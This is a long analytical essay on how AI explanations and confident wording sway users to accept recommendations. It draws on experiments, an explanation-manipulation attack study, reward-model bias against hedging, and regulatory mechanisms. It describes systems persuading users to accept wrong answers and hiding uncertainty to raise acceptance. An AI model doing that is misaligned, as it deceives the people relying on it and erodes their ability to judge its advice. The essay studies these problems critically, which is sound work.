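The largest field test was at MIT Solve, which runs contests for social ventures. For *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) recruited 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to screen 48 submissions to a global health challenge. The screeners used a list of criteria to decide whether each submission was good enough for the next round. Some criteria were objective, meaning facts could settle them, and others called for personal judgment.

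The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission and listed the criteria behind each fail. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with a written rationale.

Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission. Seeing the AI's rationale made no significant difference when the AI failed a submission on objective criteria, but on subjective criteria, screeners who saw the rationale followed the AI 12 percentage points more often. Experts and volunteers responded similarly.

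This pattern fits the distinction between explanations that users can check and those they can't. A screener can check the AI's claim that a submission lacks something the rules require. But if the AI claims that an idea isn't innovative enough, she has only its argument to go on, and a well-written argument may be enough to convince her. A designer who wanted to make doubtful recommendations look strong would do best to base them on claims that users can't check.

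The extra agreement did not lead to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later conference paper on the same experiment, analysed 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners did better with either kind of AI help than with none, but those given a rationale did no better than those given the recommendation alone. The analysis attributed the extra agreement to the rationales' persuasiveness and consistency across criteria, which suggests that screeners took coherence as a sign of correctness.

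A newer version of the research is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in the trade press report *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations alone improved decisions and rationales did not. Screeners who read a rationale were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject. As a result, they rejected more ideas that an expert panel thought should advance and overrode the AI less often when it was wrong.

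"Wrong" here means that the panel disagreed. Nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded, and the panel's judgment on subjective criteria is also open to dispute. The overall effect of the rationales may be modest. Okoone, a consultancy, summarizes the newer version in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* and puts agreement with the AI at about 75 percent in both AI conditions and 54 percent without AI. If these figures are accurate, most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself, as it did with the medical students, and the rationale mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

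### More persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be, which neither of the other two experiments did. It tested 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

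One group in each task saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to discourage skipping. After some practice, each participant made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

Marusich and colleagues preregistered the prediction that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. Reliance differed between the conditions (p = 0.03), and explanations made people follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The effect was small, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in reliance. Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive texts may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

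With two possible answers, a person who follows the AI when she would otherwise have overridden it gains accuracy if the AI is right and loses accuracy if it is wrong. Since accuracy did not change, the additional recommendations that people accepted because of the explanations must have been right only about half the time, compared with roughly 70 percent for the AI's predictions in general. The explanations apparently had their effect on the doubtful cases, which are the ones where a designer who wants acceptance needs help.

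The feedback let these participants count the AI's mistakes, but the explanations still increased their reliance on the AI. Twenty cases, though, are too few to estimate accuracy well. A system that is right 70 percent of the time will get between 10 and 17 out of 20 right in about 95 percent of such runs.

The explanations in the three styles were similar in length and reading difficulty, so the experiment didn't test the effect of longer explanations. It was also only a partial test of fluency, because the extreme version used exaggerated and manipulative language that may have put some readers off. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and co-authors, which compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. People who read the model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy. The explanations left out information the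 model had about its own uncertainty, as also happens when explanations make doubtful and clear cases look alike.

A designer might unintentionally produce explanations that make doubtful and clear cases look alike. Training a model on records of which recommendations users accepted would reward any wording that raises acceptance, including wording that works equally well in both kinds of case.

### Trust in explanations of wrong answers

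*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) examines a more deliberate version of this. It considers an attacker who can't change a system's answers but can change how it explains them, for instance by altering the instructions that control the explanation's style. The attacker aims to keep people's trust when the answer is wrong. More than 200 participants rated explained answers, some correct with an ordinary explanation and some wrong with an explanation built to persuade. The researchers varied the type of reasoning, the kind of evidence, the tone and the layout.

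Participants reported nearly the same trust in both kinds of explanation. Trust in wrong answers stayed highest when the explanation resembled expert communication, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and the field's usual style of reasoning. It also stayed higher on harder questions, and in medicine and business than in mathematics and law. Younger participants, those with less formal education and those who already trusted AI were the most vulnerable. The finding about neutral tone may help explain why the extreme style in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues had so little effect, since openly persuasive language can make readers wary.

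Equal trust in right and wrong answers can be consistent with the theory. The judge also assigns the same probability of guilt to guilty and innocent defendants with an incriminating result, because she can't tell them apart. But under the theory, this shared level of trust should fall as wrong answers become more common.

Participants in the experiment rated a series of answers. Their trust in each answer depended mainly on its explanation and little on earlier tasks. Repeatedly detecting misleading explanations gradually lowered their trust, and a run of sound ones restored it. This is some evidence that people adjust their trust to the overall quality of the explanations they see, but slowly and mainly in response to errors they notice.

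This would weaken the obedience constraint most where errors are hard to see. A user quickly finds out that a recommended restaurant has closed, but a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may never learn that the recommendation was poor. The designer could therefore add many such cases before the doctor's trust fell. However, the participants were rating their trust, and might have been more careful if there had been consequences for a wrong answer.

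### Explanations that changed little, or helped

Explanations don't always increase acceptance. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype that suggests changes to hospital shift plans. The 16 participants, mostly ward managers, reviewed six suggestions with explanations and six without. On average, they accepted 4.50 with explanations and 4.44 without (p = 0.73), and they were about equally confident either way.

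With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a suggestion, or 8 percentage points. But there are also reasons to expect a smaller effect here. The explanations were a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and the participants were experienced planners who could check them against the whole schedule, as the MIT Solve screeners could check claims about objective criteria.

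Eye tracking suggests that participants may have checked the advice less when it came with explanations. The share of viewing time they spent on the shift plan fell from 73 to 65 percent, while the share spent on the advice rose from 19 to 24 percent. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reduced the need to verify the advice by eye. That saves time when the advice is good, but a designer could exploit it to get bad advice accepted.

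Other studies found that people liked explanations without being swayed by them. Marusich and colleagues review work by Martens and co-authors in which about nine in ten general users found stories written by a language model more convincing than the technical explanations the stories were based on. The stories also improved people's understanding of the model being explained, but did not affect whether they agreed with its decisions. A designer therefore can't assume that an explanation users call convincing will raise acceptance.

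Whether an explanation reduces over-reliance may depend on how much work it takes to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could verify an AI's answer to a reading comprehension task by doing the task themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, and people simply accepted the AI's answer. The researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation if it is simpler than the task. An explanation that lets users spot a mistake at a glance would help them tell doubtful cases from clear ones, so a designer who wants the cases to look alike has reason to make explanations long or hard to verify.

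The MIT Solve data contain a hint of this protective effect. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing a submission were more likely to override the AI, particularly if they had its written rationale. It isn't clear whether reading closely exposed weak reasoning or whether screeners who already disagreed were looking for reasons to justify their view.

Showing people how uncertain a system is has a better record than giving them reasons. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study by Prabhudesai and co-authors, in which 17 lay people thought more analytically and relied less blindly on a system when they could see how uncertain it was. They also cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and co-authors, in which people adjusted their reliance more appropriately when they saw the system's uncertainty as a frequency.

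The nurse-scheduling study shows how the display can fail. When forecasts came with a shaded band for the range of likely values, participants' confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. But many couldn't read the band. When asked on which days the forecast of care demand was least uncertain, participants scored 0.38 on a measure where 1 is a perfect answer. A designer required to show which cases are doubtful and which are clear could comply with a display like this one, and users would become warier in general without learning which cases to be wary of.

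### A direct test

These experiments show that explanations can make people accept wrong advice. They don't test the obedience constraint, because none both varies how many doubtful cases share an explanation and tells users the rule. The market experiment by Erlei and colleagues came closer, since participants could work out how many bad systems shared a high score. But the score described whole systems, and participants saw no persuasive text.

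A direct test could use the three-tier tool almost unchanged. The experimenters would sort real cases into clear, borderline and poor, using a well-calibrated model's probabilities. Participants would gain one point for accepting a right recommendation, lose three for accepting a wrong one and get nothing for refusing, which sets the threshold for acceptance at a 0.75 probability of being right. The task should be one that participants can't do well by themselves, because otherwise their own evidence would change which policy is best.

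The main thing to vary is the mix of cases that get the strong explanation:

| Cases in the pool | Average quality | Informed Bayesian user | User who overrates pools by 12.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 0.95 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Clear and borderline | 0.80 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Clear, borderline and nearly half of the poor | 0.70 | Refuses | Accepts |
| All | 0.62 | Refuses | Refuses, but only just |

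The pool at 0.70 is the most informative because the two kinds of user behave differently there. The experimenters would tell half of the participants the rule in plain numbers, such as "of every 100 recommendations with this explanation, 70 are right", and tell the other half nothing about it. They would also give some participants a short label as the explanation and others a paragraph of reasons.

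The paragraphs must not reveal whether a case is clear or doubtful, or participants could tell the two apart by reading closely. The language model that writes the paragraphs should therefore not see the model's probabilities. A separate group of readers could then try to guess from the text alone which kind each case was, and the experimenters would keep only sets of texts on which these readers did no better than chance.

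Using only the pools at 0.80 and 0.70 would require eight groups. If individual acceptance rates vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups takes about 140 people per group, or 1,120 in total. That is more than three times as many as Marusich and colleagues recruited, but feasible online.

Participants should also estimate how likely each recommendation is to be right. People who know the rule may still accept recommendations from the pool in which 70 percent are right. If they estimate 70 percent and accept anyway, they understand the pool but choose badly. If they estimate 85 percent after reading a paragraph of reasons but 70 percent after seeing a label, the reasons raised their estimate above the figure they were shown. In that case, publishing the explanation policy would not be enough to protect them.

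In a further stage, some participants could play the designer. They would earn money for every acceptance, choose what share of the poor cases gets the strong explanation, and see over several rounds how acceptance responds. If users learn the chosen share, the theory predicts that designers will give the strong explanation to about a fifth of the poor cases, or somewhat fewer if users are unpredictable near the threshold. If users don't learn the share, it predicts that designers will give every case the strong explanation. The result would then depend on whether users become wary or go on accepting.

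## Deployed products: motives, pooling and binding promises

Outsiders rarely know a real product's explanation policy and have to infer it from court records, engineering posts and tests of the product. This evidence can show that a company profits when users accept its system's answers, or that the system words doubtful and clear answers in the same way, but it seldom shows that the profit is the reason for the wording.

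### Who profits from acceptance

The best-documented motive comes from medical software. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied doctors with electronic health records that displayed treatment alerts. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), the company admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid company. Practice Fusion had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, and Practice Fusion promised the opioid company a good return from the extra prescriptions.

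About $26 million of the $145 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture. The rest settled civil claims, some of which concerned thirteen other sponsored alerts. The government alleged that drug companies chose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for when doctors would see them and in some cases wrote the text. Practice Fusion admitted only to the opioid scheme, and no court ruled on the civil claims.

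The case is evidence of a motive, but not of pooled explanations. If a sponsor loosened an alert's criteria but kept its text, doctors would see the same message for doubtful patients as for clear ones. The Department of Justice doesn't compare the patients who triggered an alert, so we can't tell from its account whether this happened. It says the alerts didn't always reflect accepted medical standards, which suggests a simpler wrong. Doctors who took a paid alert for neutral guidance were mistaken about the policy behind it, so the theory's protection for informed users doesn't apply to them.

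Acceptance has a more ordinary role in coding assistants. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains this feature on records of which suggestions users accept and reject. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

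0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show it only if that chance is above 25 percent.

The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If both models had the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so training on acceptance had mostly removed suggestions that users would have rejected. Training made the tool more selective because it penalized each rejection, whereas the designer of the three-tier tool loses nothing when a user refuses.

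Jain's post is again evidence about motive, because the reward still depends on what the programmer does, not on whether the code works. A faulty suggestion that she accepts earns as much as a sound one. But she can read the suggested code, and the post doesn't describe a separate explanation that could make a weak suggestion look strong.

Others besides Cursor use the measure. Jain cites a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that GitHub Copilot skipped suggestions that scored below 15 percent. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source training framework, a new coding model goes into production if its acceptance rate beats the old model's in a test.

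Researchers on recommender systems have long treated persuasion as a legitimate aim. In a 2007 survey, Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff list seven aims of explanations, including persuasiveness (convincing users to try or buy something) and effectiveness (helping users make good decisions). They warn that too much persuasion can backfire once users realise they bought things they didn't want. The list shows that designers can pursue persuasion deliberately, but it doesn't show how any company ranks that aim.

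A designer who earns money from each acceptance could lose a large sum by marking doubtful cases. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging exactly those turns where an AI partner was wrong reduced acceptance of them from 59 to 34 percent. That drop is good for users but would reduce the designer's income.

### How models word right and wrong answers

A chatbot's answer is also a recommendation, and its wording can serve as the explanation. Users have more reason to be careful when a chatbot writes "It may have been 1912" than when it writes "It was 1912." If the wording depended on how clear or doubtful the case was, models would hedge mainly when they were likely to be wrong.

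Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested this on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They asked 142 factual questions, each in a full version and a version with a key detail missing. For example, in a question about which tribe Geronimo led, they replaced his name with "this chief".

The models hedged 25 percent of their wrong answers and 11 percent of their right ones. Unhedged answers were right 60 percent of the time, and hedged ones 36 percent. A user who needs an answer to have a 75 percent chance of being right would have to reject both kinds.

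When the detail was missing, the models responded with a request for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. More than half of the guesses were wrong, and the models hedged these about as rarely as they hedged wrong answers to complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 guesses included the assumption behind them or a mention of the missing context.

Radau (2026) found an even weaker link between hedging and wrong answers in some proprietary models. *MRI-Eval* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B on 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging. Without multiple-choice options, the models got between 37 and 61 percent right, and hedging did not predict which answers were wrong.

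Both studies measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the wording is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The same measure works for the three-tier tool.

| What the user sees | AUROC |
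|---|---|
| Three-tier tool, full disclosure | 0.86 |
| Three-tier tool, acceptance-maximising policy | 0.71 |
| Five open-weight models, hedging (Sadi and colleagues) | 0.56 |
| Four models on imaging questions, hedging (Radau) | about 0.50 |

The models' wording is less informative than the theory predicts for wary users. It could be the best choice for a designer whose users are naive, or nobody may have optimised it.

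Asking models to rate their confidence numerically doesn't help much. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), models rated their confidence in answers the researchers supplied. On a scale from 0 to 1, a right answer was rated on average only 0.056 higher than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. In 46 percent of pairs, the two got the same rating. Rewording a correct answer into its standard form raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the average difference between right and wrong answers.

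*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge authors' ages from their writing and found that stated confidence depended mainly on which model was answering. Average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100 across the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, and DeepSeek V4 gave nearly the same number every time. Similarly, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference in models' confidence between correct and incorrect answers.

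These results come from several tasks and many models, so the general pattern is fairly well supported. It is less certain how well the pattern describes consumer products. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer concisely, which leaves less room to express doubt. They and Radau also queried the models directly, whereas a finished product adds its own instructions and often a search tool.

### Why similar wording does not prove design

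A model can't reveal which cases are doubtful if it can't tell them apart from clear ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed attempts to separate right from wrong answers using models' confidence signals and found that AUROC values mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5 percent by refusing doubtful questions, it would have to give up 52 percent of its correct answers.

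They observe that providers are often unwilling to accept such a loss. This gives providers a commercial reason to keep answering, but not to hide doubt, since they can give hedged answers. The range of 0.70 to 0.85 is well above the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues measured for wording. The figures come from different models and questions, but they suggest that weak self-knowledge explains only part of the pattern.

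Training can lead a chatbot to make doubtful answers look clear, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers the way human raters would. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some of the answers scored by five reward models. All five gave a plain wrong answer a higher score than a hedged wrong one. When the right answer contained the hedge, their accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent. A chatbot trained on such scores will learn to sound sure.

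The survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) traces models' confident wording to preference training and to the text they first learn from, in which some numbers are far more common than others. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) located circuits that produce a model's stated confidence. These circuits respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

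A designer may also just want short answers and an uncluttered screen. In the nurse-scheduling study, the shaded uncertainty bands made users less confident without helping them identify which forecasts to doubt, so leaving out such a display can be reasonable.

### What would tell the causes apart

As in an audit of confidence scores, the most useful comparison is between a system's internal scores and what it displays. If the internal scores separate good cases from bad ones and the displayed text doesn't, the system has information that users aren't getting.

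Researchers have found gaps between what small models say and what can be read from their internals. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state nearly maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, though their internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does. The smallest model in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials of a balanced reasoning test, but a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, separated valid cases from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964.

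Such a gap doesn't prove intent. Nobody would profit from a model that answers yes to everything. Confident wording also appears where the developer has little direct stake in whether a user accepts a particular answer. Gemma 3 27B, which Google publishes for others to run, left 81 percent of its wrong answers unhedged in tests by Sadi and colleagues.

Internal scores are also hard to interpret. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five small models arithmetic problems in which an earlier step sometimes contained a planted error. A probe detected the error almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.98) but was barely better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. An auditor who used this probe to measure case quality would accuse the model of hiding information it didn't have.

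Different measures can support conflicting conclusions about the same text. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of models' reasoning with three measures of internal confidence. On a set of very hard questions, the model QwQ-32B was right 11 percent of the time, and its wording scored 0.55 for decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. The three measures put its internal confidence at 0.61, 0.70 and 0.82. The wording was about right by the lowest measure but far too cautious by the highest. Auditors should therefore choose their measure in advance and check that it predicts errors.

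Separating accident from design takes company records as well.

| Cause of the similar wording | Do internal scores separate right from wrong? | What the company's records would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Weak self-knowledge | Barely | Failed attempts to get better scores |
| Side effect of training | Yes | No comparison of different wordings, or a correction once staff noticed the problem |
| Wish for a simple interface | Yes | Tests of whether users understood the display |
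| Design for acceptance | Yes | A more informative version that the company dropped because acceptance fell |

A company's response to learning of the problem is also informative. Fein and colleagues greatly reduced reward models' bias against hedging by removing one direction from the models' internal representations. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to add hedges that reflect how much their answers vary when someone repeats the question, without reducing accuracy. If fixes like these work on large commercial models, a vendor that knows about them and keeps the confident wording is doing so by choice, whatever originally caused it.

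The theory suggests that outsiders could also test for pooling without internal scores, by checking whether a model's confident answers become more reliable as the model improves. They should if its habits of wording stay the same. A designer who maximises acceptance would instead use the improvement to extend confident wording to more doubtful cases, as the designer of the three-tier tool did when his clear cases improved. The reliability of confident answers would then stay close to the users' threshold across versions. A vendor that openly aimed for a fixed reliability would produce the same pattern, but it would have no reason to hide its target.

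### What binds a vendor

A binding explanation policy has to cover the model, its instructions, the cutoffs between labels and the template for the explanation text. The mechanisms that bind vendors in practice cover some of these, and several cover only average performance.

Some vendors let customers request a dated snapshot of a model, which comes closest to keeping the rule itself unchanged. Radau, for instance, used the GPT-5.4 snapshot dated 5 March 2026. When he ran the 1,365 multiple-choice questions twice, GPT-5.4's answers differed on only 17 and Claude Opus 4.6's on 2.

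But a supplier that keeps a model snapshot fixed can still change the instructions. In questions about General Electric scanners, Radau added a sentence telling the models which scanner to assume, and the share of hedged responses fell from 1.7 to 0.07 percent. That was a sensible clarification, but a supplier could add a sentence that discouraged hedging and truthfully say that the model hadn't changed. Another limitation is that the promise protects the customer who requested the snapshot, who may not be the person reading the answers.

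Cursor can release a new version of Tab, its code-suggestion model, and collect the data for the next one in 1.5 to 2 hours. Because it handles over 400 million requests a day, the company can quickly see how a change affects how often programmers accept suggestions. A single programmer may never see enough suggestions from one version to judge it.

Published accuracy figures give only an average. The three-tier tool's recommendations are right 62 percent of the time whether the designer discloses everything or nothing. A separate figure for each label would be more useful, because users would know how accurate the pool they are accepting is, though not which cases in it are doubtful. Accuracy also depends on the test. The models that Radau tested without answer options scored 37 to 61 percent, though they had scored 93 to 97 percent with options. On questions about operating the scanners,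 the best score without options was about 30 percent.

US medical-device law goes further. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a particular device, and a significant change generally requires a new application. Since a 2022 amendment, a manufacturer can avoid reapplying by including a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each update must pass and the risks. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

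Such a plan could fix the explanation policy if it specified which cases get which label. If its tests measure only average performance, it leaves room for pooling. Suppose an update to the three-tier tool must keep recommendations with the strong explanation right at least 75 percent of the time. If the tool becomes more accurate on the clear cases, the manufacturer can give the strong explanation to more poor cases and still pass. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that supports clinicians' decisions from device law if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. That condition at least favours explanations that users can check.

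The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also help deployers interpret the system's output. Substantial changes to the system require a new assessment unless the provider set them out in advance.

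These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Even then, the accuracy duty will concern average performance. A provider could declare that its strong explanations are right 75 percent of the time, tell deployers to read them that way, and plausibly meet both duties while pooling clear cases with poor ones. The declaration would still give users a figure to hold the provider to. But it goes to the deployer, such as a bank, so the employee who sees the explanation will benefit only if the bank passes it on.

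The arrangement that regulates the explanation policy most closely came out of the Practice Fusion case. The company's agreement with prosecutors required an independent organisation to review and approve every sponsored alert before it went live. Such a reviewer can check which patients trigger the alert and what the text tells the doctor, as well as the alert's average accuracy. But the requirement applied to one company after a criminal investigation, and only to sponsored alerts. If the company had adjusted an unsponsored alert to raise its own acceptance figures, the rule would not have required outside approval.
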